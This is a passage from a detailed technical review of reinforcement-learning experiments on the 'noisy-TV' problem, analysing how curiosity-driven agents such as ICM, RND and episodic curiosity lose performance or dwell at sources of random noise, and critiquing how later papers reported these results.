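| Agent | No television | 3 pictures | 10 pictures | 30 pictures | Noise | Noise Action |
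|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 27.0 ± 5.1 | 11.5 ± 2.1 | 10.9 ± 1.8 | 8.5 ± 1.5 | 11.6 ± 1.9 | 9.8 ± 1.5 |
| PPO + ICM | 23.8 ± 2.8 | 10.0 ± 1.2 | 10.5 ± 1.2 | 6.9 ± 1.0 | 7.7 ± 1.1 | 7.6 ± 1.1 |
| PPO + episodic curiosity (offline) | 26.2 ± 1.9 | 19.8 ± 0.7 | 15.3 ± 0.4 | 13.1 ± 0.3 | 18.7 ± 0.8 | 14.8 ± 0.4 |
| PPO + episodic curiosity (online) | 41.6 ± 1.7 | 24.3 ± 2.1 | 26.6 ± 2.8 | 18.5 ± 0.6 | 28.2 ± 2.4 | 18.9 ± 1.9 |
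| PPO + Grid Oracle | 56.7 ± 1.3 | 37.7 ± 0.7 | 37.1 ± 0.7 | 37.4 ± 0.7 | 38.8 ± 0.8 | 39.3 ± 0.8 |

Every agent does worse with every television. Expressed as a share of the score without one, the losses are:

| | 3 pictures | 10 pictures | 30 pictures | Noise | Noise Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 57% | 60% | 69% | 57% | 64% |
| PPO + ICM | 58% | 56% | 71% | 68% | 68% |
| PPO + episodic curiosity (offline) | 24% | 42% | 50% | 29% | 44% |
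| PPO + episodic curiosity (online) | 42% | 36% | 56% | 32% | 55% |
| PPO + Grid Oracle | 34% | 35% | 34% | 32% | 31% |

Without a television, the ICM agent scores 0.88 times as much as plain PPO. When the television shows 3, 10 and 30 pictures, the ratio is 0.87, 0.96 and 0.81 respectively. It is 0.66 in the "Noise" condition and 0.78 in the "Noise Action" condition.

### How much is left for curiosity to explain

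If each television had reduced the ICM agent's score by the same percentage as plain PPO's, the ICM agent would have scored 10.2 under "Noise". It scored 7.7, which leaves 2.5 of the 16.1 points it lost, or about 16%, unexplained. The unexplained loss is 1.0 point under "Noise Action", 0.6 with 30 pictures and 0.1 with 3. With 10 pictures, the ICM agent did slightly better than this calculation predicts. Comparing points lost instead of percentages leaves even less to explain, because the ICM agent lost more points than plain PPO only under "Noise" (16.1 against 15.4).

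The "Noise" result is probably not due to chance. The ratio fell from 0.88 to 0.66, which is about five standard errors with 30 seeds and would still be nearly three with the 10 runs mentioned in an earlier version of the paper. The fall to 0.78 under "Noise Action" is about two standard errors, which is weak evidence at best. The three picture versions show no clear change.

The ratio doesn't fall steadily as the number of pictures grows, even though more pictures should make the television more attractive to an agent that seeks surprise, as in the earlier arithmetic with ten and a hundred channels. Both agents' scores are lowest with 30 pictures, which suggests that a more varied screen hinders an agent whether or not it is curious.

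One reason not to conclude that curiosity is harmless here is that the scores may have been near a floor. Even aimless wandering earns some reward on "Sparse". If the television lowered plain PPO's score most of the way to that level, an agent with an additional problem could not score much lower. Savinov and colleagues don't give a random agent's score, so it's hard to say how much room remained, but there was at least some, since the ICM agent scored as low as 6.9.

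The other is that ICM scored below plain PPO on this task even without a television. The bonus wasn't helping, so the scores couldn't show a distractor removing its benefit.

### Static that ICM should have ignored

ICM fell furthest behind plain PPO when the agent did not control the noise. If the problem were an attraction to changing channels, we would expect the largest gap when the agent did control it. The result is also unexpected for inverse-dynamics features, which Pathak and colleagues designed to ignore noise the agent does not control. In 2017 their agent had coped with static over 40% of its view, and here the static covered only 25%. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (2020) still summarises ICM's features as focusing on information relevant to the agent, which was the intention but does not fit this result as well.

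The static can't have attracted the ICM agent in the ordinary sense, because no action brings more of it. In the 2017 maze, a constant bonus might have given the agent a reason to avoid the goal, but it wouldn't here, because reaching a goal doesn't end the episode.

A more likely explanation is that the features encoded some of the static, which made the bonus fluctuate at random. PPO would then have more trouble learning which actions led to the occasional +10, because a second, meaningless reward changed at every step. The static may also have made it harder to infer the agent's actions, which would have made the features worse. In either case, curiosity would hurt performance even if the agent didn't seek out the noise. Savinov and colleagues could have checked whether the features encoded the static by freezing it for a trained agent and measuring how much the intrinsic reward changed.

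The ICM agent could have been attracted to either kind of button, but the supplement doesn't report whether it pressed the button more often than plain PPO did. The supplement links to videos of the "Image Action" and "Noise" versions, but Savinov and colleagues cite them to show that episodic curiosity still explores reasonably well, not that an ICM agent presses the button.

### Why an agent without curiosity suffers

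Savinov and colleagues write that performance deteriorates in almost all cases "because of any source of stochasticity". They are right to include all the methods, but besides adding randomness, the television hides a quarter of the view, including part of the floor and whatever is ahead on the right.

Grid Oracle helps to separate these effects. Nothing on the screen can corrupt its bonus, but it still loses about a third of its score. The loss is nearly the same for a few pictures, many pictures and constantly changing static. The hidden view, which is the same in every version, explains this pattern better than the randomness does. A blank rectangle in the same corner would have tested this directly.

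The extra action doesn't seem to hurt Grid Oracle, which scores marginally higher with "Noise Action" than with "Noise". An agent with a steady reward for moving can learn not to use that action. Plain PPO's score drops from 11.6 with "Noise" to 9.8 with "Noise Action". If it mostly acts at random, the tenth action takes up 10% of its moves, which would account for roughly 1.2 points of the 1.8-point drop.

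Plain PPO's score falls by much more than a third, perhaps because it gets less feedback. The policy network receives the television as part of the image and has to learn to ignore it. Grid Oracle gets feedback whenever it enters a new cell, but plain PPO learns only from the goals it happens to reach. If the television makes it reach goals less often, it also has less to learn from, which lowers its score further. Plain PPO's score fell from 11.5 with 3 pictures to 8.5 with 30, while Grid Oracle's hardly changed, which is consistent with this explanation.

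The cleanest experiment would have shown the television only to the curiosity module and left the policy's view alone. Plain PPO would then be unaffected by construction, and any loss in the ICM agent would have to come through its bonus. (The button versions would need a dummy button for plain PPO as well.)

### The button and episodic curiosity

The clearest sign that a button does harm through curiosity comes from episodic curiosity, the method that Savinov and colleagues proposed as the remedy. The offline version's score falls from 18.7 with "Noise" to 14.8 with "Noise Action", and the online version's falls from 28.2 to 18.9.

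The supplement's results for "Very Sparse" show a larger gap. Online episodic curiosity scores 40.5 without a television, 26.0 with "Noise" and 12.5 with "Noise Action". It scores 17.8 with 10 pictures and 16.8 with 30. Grid Oracle scores 54.3 without a television and between 35.4 and 36.3 with one, and its scores for the two kinds of static are almost identical (35.5 and 35.4). So neither the hidden corner nor the mere presence of another action can easily explain why the online agent loses about half its score when it gets control of the static.

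The way the reachability network learns may explain this. Static that stays up until the next press is a good clue to how far apart two views are, because two views with the same pattern are probably close together in time, whereas static that changes at every step doesn't help.

If an agent chooses evenly among ten actions, one of which presses the button, the chance that it hasn't pressed the button is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ over 5 steps and $0.9^{25} \approx 0.07$ over 25. Two views 5 steps apart are about eight times as likely to share a pattern as two views 25 steps apart. A network that learns this correlation will tend to rate views with different patterns as far apart, so the agent can make an old place look new by pressing the button. As with the gun, training pairs with one view from before a press and one from after should weaken the effect but wouldn't remove it.

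By the same reasoning, a smaller set of pictures should cause less trouble, because old pictures reappear sooner. With 3 pictures, the chance of a match is 0.73 at 5 steps and 0.38 at 25, compared with 0.60 and 0.10 with 30 pictures. The score for offline episodic curiosity does fall as the set grows, from 19.8 with 3 pictures to 15.3 with 10 and 13.1 with 30, although the online version does slightly better with 10 pictures than with 3. This explanation is inferred from the scores, and counting button presses would test it.

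Episodic curiosity still beats plain PPO and ICM on both tasks with every television. Savinov and colleagues call it "reasonably robust", which is fair relative to the other methods, but the noise still lowers the agent's score by up to 69%.

### Later uses of the same television

"Very Sparse" is the better place to look for harm to ICM, because ICM had a small lead over plain PPO there without a television (11.2 against 8.6). *Prioritized Generative Replay* (2024) includes a re-run of the "Noise" version on both tasks, with 10 seeds and 10 million steps. The averages were:

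| Agent | Sparse, Noise | Very Sparse, Noise |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.3 ± 2.7 | 4.1 ± 2.4 |
| PPO + ICM | 5.6 ± 1.8 | 2.8 ± 1.0 |
| PPO + RND | 8.2 ± 1.9 | 4.0 ± 1.1 |
| PPO + episodic curiosity (online) | 16.3 ± 3.6 | 12.9 ± 1.9 |

ICM again scores lower than plain PPO. On "Very Sparse" its score is 0.68 times PPO's, compared with 1.3 times in the original experiment without a television. If that comparison is sound, static made ICM's slightly helpful bonus harmful, and the "Sparse" scores understate the harm to ICM.

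The comparison is uncertain, though, because the re-run has no condition without a television and its agents trained for half as many steps as those in the original. The two gaps between ICM and plain PPO in the re-run are also only about 1.6 standard errors each, so either could be due to chance.

*Prioritized Generative Replay* is mainly about training agents partly on artificial experience from a generative model. When ICM's prediction error only guided what the model generated and was not used as a reward, the agent scored 9.3 on "Sparse" and 5.7 on "Very Sparse", somewhat above plain PPO. An agent that isn't rewarded for prediction errors has no reason to seek them out. However, the artificial experience alone may have raised the scores, and the experiment didn't test it without a curiosity measure.

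*Drop-Bottleneck* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) used all three televisions to test another memory-based bonus, in both DeepMind Lab and VizDoom. The method learns to discard features that don't help match one observation with the next. That should remove static that changes at every step, but a picture that stays up until the next press helps with the matching, so the method should be less likely to discard it.

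In their introduction, Kim and colleagues write that the performance of curiosity-based methods "dramatically degrades" when a television changes channel in response to the agent's actions, and cite Savinov and colleagues among others. The scores do fall dramatically, but Kim and colleagues don't mention there that plain PPO's score fell by about as much, even though plain PPO is one of their own baselines. A reader would attribute the drop to curiosity, when on "Sparse" an agent without curiosity had most of the same drop.

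## October 2018: Montezuma's Revenge and the claim that RND is immune

In August 2018, Burda and colleagues had seen no sign of the noisy-TV problem in their games, so they built a television to produce it. By October, Burda and some of the same colleagues had come across the problem in an Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. Their paper on RND, a new form of curiosity, reports that an agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen ended up going back and forth between two rooms and scored far less than an agent with no curiosity. RND did much better, and OpenAI's announcement called it "immune" to the noisy-TV problem. That description is fair if the television's pictures repeat, but fresh static never repeats, and a later test found that RND's reward was highest at the television.

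### Predicting a fixed random network

RND (Random Network Distillation) uses two neural networks, which both receive the newest observation. The *target* network has random weights that never change, and it turns the image into a list of numbers. The *predictor* network trains to produce the same list. The intrinsic reward is the squared difference,

$$i_t = \big\|\hat{f}(x_{t+1}) - f(x_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

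where $f$ is the target and $\hat{f}$ the predictor. Neither network receives the action or the previous observation, so the predictor isn't forecasting anything. The numbers themselves are arbitrary. The method works because the predictor becomes accurate on images like those it has trained on and stays inaccurate on others, so its error measures how unfamiliar an image is.

Burda and colleagues checked this with handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of 0s and one other digit, varied the proportions while keeping the total fixed, and tested it on new images of the other digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose.

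Burda and colleagues also answer the objection that a sufficiently good training method might turn the predictor into an exact copy of the target network. The error would then be zero on every image, familiar or not, and the agent would lose all curiosity. They reply that ordinary training doesn't generalise that well, as the results with digits show. So RND depends on the predictor doing badly on images it hasn't trained on, which is also why it has trouble with static.

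### Which errors the fixed target removes

Random outcomes, one of the four causes of prediction error that Burda and colleagues list, lead to the noisy-TV problem. RND should remove this cause because the target always produces the same output for the same image. It should also remove the third cause, a model that is too weak or lacks information, because the image alone determines the output and the experimenter can give the predictor an architecture that can represent the target exactly.

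The remaining causes of prediction error are too little data, which a curious agent should respond to, and training that fails to find the best model. Burda and colleagues don't claim to have removed the second of these.

If the predictor's error on each picture of the ten-channel television starts at 2.0 and halves each time the picture appears, like the error in the corridor, the agent can earn a total reward of at most 4.0 from one picture and 40 from the whole television. With a forward model's error as the reward, the same television gives the agent 0.9 per step forever.

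### The same agent with a different prediction problem

To compare RND with ordinary prediction error, Burda and colleagues changed the prediction problem and kept the learning algorithm, discounting and reward rescaling the same. In the "dynamics" version, the predictor receives the current observation and the action, and predicts random features of the next observation. This comparison is much cleaner than the one between ICM and episodic curiosity. Burda and colleagues expected the two versions to produce similar results, except where the dynamics agent could exploit randomness.

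The RND experiments used six Atari games in which rewards are hard to find. Most ran for 1.97 billion frames, or about 490 million decisions by the agent, roughly 25 times the limit in the DeepMind Lab experiments. All the games had *sticky actions*, meaning that with probability 0.25 the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the one it just chose. Researchers add this randomness because an Atari game otherwise responds identically every time, so an agent could succeed by memorising a sequence of button presses.

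The final average scores were:

| Game | RND | PPO, no curiosity | Dynamics | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the dynamics agent scored less than a sixth of what plain PPO did, so the agent did worse with the curiosity bonus than without it. This comparison was impossible in the Unity maze, where PPO scored zero even without a television.

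The size of the gap is less certain. Burda and colleagues give no measure of spread with these averages. They ran three seeds with one type of policy network and five with another, and their text and captions are inconsistent about which type they used in the comparison with the dynamics agent. They also warn that scores in this game include many outliers, because a run can depend on a single choice, such as which way to leave the first room. PPO's score was not due to chance, though, because other groups had reliably reached about 2,500 without special exploration methods.

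The other games provide weaker evidence. Burda and colleagues describe the dynamics agent as significantly worse than RND in Solaris, but the listed scores differ by only 1%. In Pitfall! no agent found any points, so a distractor couldn't have lowered the score. In Venture the dynamics agent did almost as well as RND, while PPO scored zero. Venture had sticky actions too, so this kind of randomness doesn't always ruin prediction-error curiosity.

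### Back and forth between two rooms

Burda and colleagues found that at the end of training in Montezuma's Revenge, the dynamics agent was oscillating between two rooms, which they attribute to sticky actions. When the character is near the edge of a room, the model can't predict whether one more step will take the character across, so its prediction error stays high however long the agent trains.

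Suppose that the character stands one step from the right-hand edge, and that the agent has just moved left and now chooses right. With probability 0.75 the character crosses and the next room fills the screen. With probability 0.25 it moves left again and the screen hardly changes. If the squared distance between the features of the two possible screens is $D$, even the best prediction has an expected error of

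$$0.75 \times 0.25 \times D \approx 0.19\,D$$

In the middle of a room, the same slip shifts the character by a few pixels, so $D$ is tiny. At the edge it decides which room appears. (This treats the repeat as one random event per step, which is a simplification.)

If the agent had already been moving right, repeating the previous action would make no difference and the outcome would be certain. To produce the randomness, the agent has to keep changing its action near the edge, which it does by going back and forth.

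In *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, the conference version of their 2021 paper, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) argue that an agent can't trap itself with the noise from sticky actions because that noise doesn't depend on its policy. They are wrong because the agent can choose to be where a repeated action has large consequences, even though the probability of a repeat is the same everywhere.

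The evidence that the agent spent its time at the boundary is again only observational. Burda and colleagues don't report the number of crossings, the share of steps near the edge or the intrinsic reward in each room. OpenAI's post shows video clips next to the explanation. The observation is still better evidence of lasting behaviour than the clip of the agent in front of the television, because Burda and colleagues describe what the agent does "at convergence", meaning after its training had settled. They also mention similar behaviour in Pitfall! and Private Eye.

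Sticky actions may not have been the whole cause. The predictor received one frame at a time, and a single frame doesn't show which way a character or an enemy is moving. This missing information may have caused some of the error. The paper doesn't report a run of the dynamics agent without sticky actions, which would be the obvious control.

Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, ran this control with a different prediction-error agent, BYOL-Explore, which predicts features that it learns during training. They counted the rooms it reached in Montezuma's Revenge, with three seeds per condition. When curiosity was its only reward, the agent made almost no progress with sticky actions, and adding the game's rewards helped only marginally. Without sticky actions, it did as well as their modified version, which is designed to ignore unpredictable outcomes. The modified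 version explored most of the rooms even with sticky actions, so they hadn't made the game too hard to explore. This is strong evidence that sticky actions can stop a prediction-error agent from exploring this game, but it doesn't show that BYOL-Explore got stuck at a room boundary.

### Was the trap part of the game?

Sticky actions probably explain why Burda and colleagues had seen nothing like this in their August games. *See, Hear, Explore* (2020) contrasts Atari environments like those of the August study with the "sticky" versions that researchers recommended later, which implies that the August games had no such randomness. (The curiosity method in that paper, which is based on associating sounds with images, showed similar trends with and without sticky actions.)

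The rooms were part of the game, but the experimenters had added the randomness to prevent memorisation, not to distract a curious agent. According to OpenAI's post, they had expected curiosity to work well in such a largely deterministic game. The result is therefore stronger evidence than the television experiment that the problem can arise unintentionally.

Once the RND agent had collected the points it could reliably get, it often settled into interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that the agent rarely experiences such moments because they are hard to reach, so the predictor remains inaccurate on them.

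On video, the RND agent hopping over a skull and the dynamics agent hopping between rooms might look equally stuck. Burda and colleagues diagnose the noisy-TV problem only in the dynamics agent, based on what they know about its reward. The scores support some distinction, since the RND agent began its hopping after collecting points and the dynamics agent collected very few. But without a record of intrinsic reward by location, we can't tell how much the causes of the two behaviors differed.

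### When no picture comes back

RND has an advantage at the room boundary because both rooms soon become familiar. The predictor has trained on each many times, so its error is small whichever one appears. The agent can't predict which room comes next, but RND's error doesn't depend on that prediction.

In the earlier calculation, each of the ten channels became less rewarding every time it reappeared. But if the screen shows static and every picture is new, the agent can collect the full reward of 2.0 at every step. Under Burda and colleagues' classification, this prediction error comes from too little data, which is the one cause that RND is supposed to reward.

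The arithmetic assumes, not quite correctly, that training on one image of static doesn't help with the next. Suppose the target just multiplied each pixel by a fixed weight and added up the results. Images in the Atari experiments had 84 by 84 pixels, so 7,056 independent images of static would be enough to work out all the weights, and the error on static would then stay at zero. A real target network has several layers and is much harder to learn. RND's error on static, unlike a forward model's, is therefore reducible in principle, but it may stay high for longer than any experiment lasts.

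Jarrett and colleagues tested the two kinds of randomness separately in a small maze, where the agent saw only the 5 by 5 squares around it and had no task reward. RND explored the whole maze without noise and also when blocks in the maze moved at random, presumably because the small view limits how many ways a moving block can look. It did worse when a layer of random pixels covered a quarter of the frames, and much worse when the agent could bring up that layer by standing still. The modified BYOL-Explore agent coped with the noise in all these conditions, so the random pixels alone didn't make the maze impossible to explore.

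This may be why RND performed about as well as plain PPO in the 2024 re-run of the DeepMind Lab experiment, where the agent could not control the static.

### A television the agent can watch anywhere

*Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) tested RND against static that the agent controls. The agent searches a 3D maze for a red box, which gives a reward of +1. It can turn left, turn right, move forward or "watch TV". Watching TV works anywhere in the maze and replaces the agent's view with a new image of white noise each time.

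The experiment compared plain PPO, RND, an ensemble method and a modified RND with a "surprise memory". Le and colleagues define the surprise as the list of differences between the predictor's output and the target's. In the modified RND, a second system, which includes a memory of surprises from the current episode, reconstructs this list, and its reconstruction error becomes the intrinsic reward. A prediction error that follows a familiar pattern should therefore produce little reward, even if it is large.

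Le and colleagues measured intrinsic reward at seven moments in an episode: two of static, three of ordinary walls and two with the red box in view. Both RND and the modified version gave the highest reward for static, but the modified version gave less for static than RND and more for the red box. The rewards are rescaled within the episode, so they show which moments gave each agent the most reward but not how large the raw errors were. They are still direct evidence of attraction to static, which most earlier experiments lacked.

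After 4 million training steps, the modified version had an average task score of 0.9 over five runs, compared with 0.85 for plain PPO, which has no curiosity. Le and colleagues don't state RND's score but say that the modification improved it by around 25%. That puts RND's score at about 0.72, or 0.65 if they mean percentage points, and both are lower than plain PPO's.

The agent's score near 0.7 means that it found the box most of the time, so the television didn't capture it in any strong sense. The experiment also didn't include a maze without a television. PPO already did well in this maze, so an exploration bonus might have lowered the score even without any static.

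Le and colleagues counted how often the agents watched television. RND watched more than the modified version throughout training. They show these counts only as curves and leave out plain PPO, so we can't tell whether RND watched more than an agent without curiosity. An agent that chose evenly among the four actions would watch on a quarter of its steps.

They think RND struggles because it needs a great many samples to learn to copy a complicated random network on white noise. They speculate that the memory does better because it can learn to pass the noise straight through. It can do this only partially, since its network compresses more than a thousand numbers into a layer of 32 units. Static still produced the highest reward with the memory too. A version that counted similar surprises instead of reconstructing them did worse, possibly because white noise kept registering as new.

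Other tests also show that RND can fail. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found it "also susceptible to noisy TVs". In the grid world of *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), RND that received fresh television pixels failed in much the same way as plain prediction error.

### From "obviates" to "immune"

In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues claim only that RND "obviates" two causes of prediction error, random outcomes and an inadequate model. This is true of the target that the predictor has to match, and the tests with static don't contradict it. The paper reports no run of RND with a television.

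In OpenAI's post, by Burda and Edwards, the claim became "These choices make RND immune to the noisy-TV problem." The post lists three causes of prediction error but leaves out failed training, and it doesn't report an experiment with RND and a television either. Its example of the noisy-TV problem is a television playing static. The argument for RND is weakest in that case, although a reader of the post would expect an RND agent to lose interest in the static.

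Later summaries repeated the stronger claim. The blog post *How to Break Your Random Network Distillation* is about ways RND can fail, but it says that RND is "not susceptible" to the problem. Its three examples of failure are a predictor that generalises too well, a badly initialised target and a bug that reset the target every episode. The bug raised the agent's rewards because the predictor had to keep starting again. Fresh static has a similar effect because it keeps giving the predictor something new to learn. The text of a Towards Data Science article describes RND as a proposed solution, which is a weaker claim than its heading, "Avoiding Procrastination".

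Researchers also adopted the idea. Mavor-Parker and colleagues write that people usually assume RND is robust, and they cite the RND paper as earlier work showing that it can evade stochastic traps. In that paper, RND does well in a game where a dynamics agent got stuck at a doorway, a trap made of two familiar pictures. Jarrett and colleagues' table of methods lists RND as robust to every kind of noise, but their text adds that sufficiently diffuse noise may still trap it.

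## 2021 to 2026: tests that measure time spent at the distractor

By the end of 2018, several groups had watched a curious agent linger at a source of noise, but none had published what share of its time it spent there. Later experiments compared more methods under more controlled conditions, yet most still measured only points scored or states visited. *Curiosity-Critic*, a workshop paper from 2026, does report time spent at the noise. Half of its test world is noise, and an agent rewarded for raw prediction error ended up spending practically all its time in that half. Rewarding learning progress is meant to prevent this, but an agent rewarded for a simple form of it ended with a worse model than an agent that wandered at random.

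### A button that scrambles half the view

Besides their digit test, which had no agent, Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested agents in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds where the agent sees nearby tiles as numeric codes and opens doors to get from room to room. The only effect of "done", one of the agent's seven actions, was to replace about half of the next observation with random codes. The agent could trigger this noise from anywhere.

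The agents trained in worlds of four and six rooms, with task reward and intrinsic reward weighted equally and five seeds per method. Without the noise, an agent rewarded for prediction error visited more states than an agent with no curiosity. Adding the noise greatly reduced the number of states it visited. RND also did well without the noise and poorly with it. An *ensemble* agent, which trains several forward models and is rewarded when their predictions disagree, explored more than the agent with no curiosity in both conditions. The button therefore didn't prevent exploration in general, so the prediction-error reward probably caused the drop.

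Mavor-Parker and colleagues propose fixing this with a forward model that predicts the variance of the next observation as well as its average. The reward is the squared error minus this predicted variance. Raising a setting called $\lambda$ makes the model treat less of the error as noise, which brings the reward closer to plain prediction error.

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the repaired agent found 100 new states without the noise and 92 with it. With $\lambda = 1$, the value given by the standard statistical derivation, it found 85 without the noise and 5 with it. These counts cover one of 16 copies of the agent running in parallel. An agent that finds only five new states is hardly moving, which is strong indirect evidence that it stayed at the distractor. A count of "done" actions would have confirmed this directly.

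Mavor-Parker and colleagues also added a television to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders. An extra action replaced the next frame with a random photograph, tiled across the screen. The agents received only intrinsic reward, again with five seeds, and were judged by game score, which in Mario is the distance covered. With the television, plain prediction error on pixels did much worse than the repaired version. The television also lowered the scores of inverse-dynamics features and RND, which had been the better methods without it. The ensemble agent did worse too, especially when the Mario television showed random pixels instead of photographs.

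These results are harder to interpret than the MiniGrid ones because the comparison agents, which had no curiosity, played without the television. In Space Invaders, the comparison was a random agent's score from Burda and colleagues, and in Mario it was PPO in the unmodified game. Choosing the television also uses up a turn and hides the game for a frame, which could lower any agent's score.

Scores may also fall late in training for reasons other than capture. When Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained ordinary curious agents for longer in Mario, performance eventually declined in all three runs with inverse-dynamics features and in two of three with pixel prediction. They attribute the decline to boredom with the familiar parts of the level.

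### Bank Heist, a trap that nobody planted

The Atari game Bank Heist trapped an agent even without an added television. The player drives a car through mazes and robs banks. Each time the car leaves a maze through the side of the screen, the banks reappear in different places. Mavor-Parker and colleagues noticed in existing gameplay videos that an agent with inverse-dynamics features kept going in and out of mazes while dropping dynamite. The agent apparently could not predict where the banks would reappear or when the dynamite would explode.

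Mavor-Parker and colleagues checked whether this behaviour reduced exploration by training agents on intrinsic reward alone and measuring how much of the maze the car covered in an average episode. The agent with inverse-dynamics features explored at first, but then its coverage fell. In the earlier version of the paper, which used three seeds for this game, coverage dropped sharply just as the game score rose. Banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, which earned the agent points.

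The trap therefore improved the agent's score, although the agent never received the points as reward. The August 2018 study judged Atari agents mainly by game score, so a trap like this would have looked like success there.

The result is limited because most of the other curious agents were relatively unaffected, though they didn't explore especially well either. Coverage per episode also depends on how long episodes last. One version of the repaired agent learned to avoid the police by not robbing banks, and some of its episodes were so long that they hadn't ended when training did.

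It's also doubtful that the trap involved true randomness. An unmodified Atari game is deterministic, so Bank Heist may resemble the gun in DeepMind Lab more than a television with random channels.

### A noisy wall and a noisy button

Hou and colleagues compared noise that runs by itself with noise that the agent triggers. They used a 3D maze of three rooms with no task reward and ran ten seeds per method. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed new random pixels at every step. In another, choosing the idle action replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. The wall is closer to the original thought experiment than most of the televisions described so far, because it stays in one place and the agent can turn towards or away from it.

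Their own agent is rewarded for learning progress. An error model predicts how large the forward model's error would have been before its latest update, and the reward is this prediction minus the current error. This agent visited 1,434 of the 2,176 states in the maze with the noisy wall and 1,340 in the maze with the noisy button, more than any other method. Without noise, an agent rewarded for getting far from the states in its memory visited the most states, 1,276.

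Hou and colleagues write that all the other methods became significantly worse with noise, particularly with the button, but their averages suggest that at least one did not. The learning-progress agent averaged 1,347.6 states over the three conditions, 95.3 more than the second-best method's 1,252.3. No method visited more than 1,276.1 states without noise. If the second-best average belongs to a single method, that method must have averaged at least 1,240 states in the two noisy mazes, at most 3% fewer than without noise. It may still have lost more than 3% with the button and gained with the wall.

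By the same arithmetic, the learning-progress agent explored about 1,269 states without noise, and 13% more when one wall showed static. A noisy wall shouldn't help an agent explore, so some of the differences between conditions are probably due to chance, or to something about the wall other than its unpredictability.

Hou and colleagues included ICM in the maze experiment but show its coverage only as curves. They didn't record how long any agent spent looking at the wall, which would have been the most direct test of the thought experiment.

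The harm to a prediction-error agent is clearer in another test by Hou and colleagues, based on the control problem MountainCar. A car has to swing back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. The noisy version adds an extra control. When the agent sets it above zero, the car freezes and random numbers replace the readings of its position and speed. Hou and colleagues divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited, over five seeds.

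| Agent | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| ICM | 90.9% ± 5.1 | 12.8% ± 3.2 |
| RND | 45.5% ± 14.5 | 28.0% ± 10.1 |
| Predicted noise subtracted | 33.0% ± 12.3 | 13.2% ± 4.6 |
| Ensemble | 91.2% ± 2.0 | 61.0% ± 5.0 |
| Learning progress | 76.5% ± 9.1 | 67.0% ± 14.6 |

Even an agent with no curiosity would lose some coverage in this design, because varying the extra control evenly around zero would freeze its car on half of its steps. But all these agents had the same control, and ICM lost far more coverage than the ensemble agent did from almost the same starting point. Since the car can't move while the agent receives noise, ICM's low coverage is good evidence that it spent much of its time receiving noise. A count of frozen steps would have confirmed this, and a test of an agent with no curiosity would have shown how much loss to expect from the control alone.

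The third row shows the method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues, which explored poorly here even without noise and covered no more than ICM with noise. It had worked well in their own tests, so it evidently needs the right settings or environment. Under noise, the ensemble and learning-progress agents differ by less than one standard error, so this test doesn't show which of them copes better.

### A world that is half noise

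*Curiosity-Critic* has the simplest environment and the most informative measurements of these experiments. The environment is an open grid of 30 by 30 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the left half keeps its own fixed pattern, while each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and its world model has to predict the pattern in the current cell from the cell's row and column.

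The agent starts on the noisy side of the boundary and has no task. It keeps a running average of the intrinsic reward it has received in each cell. With probability 0.3 it moves at random, and otherwise it moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest average. All the curious agents share this rule and the same world model, so only their rewards differ.

The table gives the model's average error on the 450 learnable cells after 35,000 steps, reported as the mean and standard deviation over five seeds. It also gives the share of time the agents spent in the learnable half late in training.

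| Agent | Final model error | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.114 ± 0.147 | about 0% |
| RND, given the pattern | 6.842 ± 0.212 | 1.3% |
| Visit counts | 5.588 ± 0.794 | 58.7% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.939 ± 0.398 | 32.2% |
| Random exploration | 2.348 ± 0.377 | 42.6% |
| RND, given the position | 2.220 ± 0.109 | 52.8% |
| Learned noise estimate | 1.858 ± 0.080 | 70.9% |
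| True noise level | 1.736 ± 0.063 | 95.3% |

The raw-error agent's share of time in the learnable half fell from 11.2% early in training to essentially zero by step 15,000, and stayed there for the remaining 20,000 steps. The random agent spent 42.6% of its time there, so starting on the noisy side doesn't fully explain the raw-error agent's low share. This is direct evidence of dwelling, and the strongest evidence among these experiments that dwelling can last. At the end of training, the raw-error agent's model was no more accurate on the learnable half than an untrained one.

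The last row of the table shows that the reward for noise caused this. Even a perfect model would make an average error of $0.5\sqrt{200} \approx 7.07$ on a random pattern. The agent in the last row received the same reward as the raw-error agent, except that the experimenters subtracted 7.07 in the noisy cells and set negative rewards to zero. With that change, the agent spent 95.3% of its time in the learnable half.

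An agent wouldn't normally know the true noise level. *Curiosity-Critic* therefore proposes training a second network, the critic, to estimate how much error will remain after learning, and subtracting that estimate from the current error. By step 400, the critic's estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the true noise level, long before the world model had learned the fixed patterns. It apparently takes much less data to recognise that a cell is hard to predict than to learn to predict it.

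The two RND agents differ only in the input to their networks. Only the agent given the position ends slightly ahead of random exploration, because positions, unlike fresh patterns, repeat.

Time in the learnable half does not fully explain the agents' final error. The agent rewarded for entering rarely visited cells spent more time in the learnable half than the random agent did, yet its final error was more than twice as high. *Curiosity-Critic* attributes this to the agent spending too much time on noise, but the random agent spent even more time on noise.

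More likely, the count-based agent kept returning to a few learnable cells instead of spreading its visits over all 450. The number of different cells each agent visited would show whether this is right. If so, the count-based agent learned little for a reason unrelated to noise.

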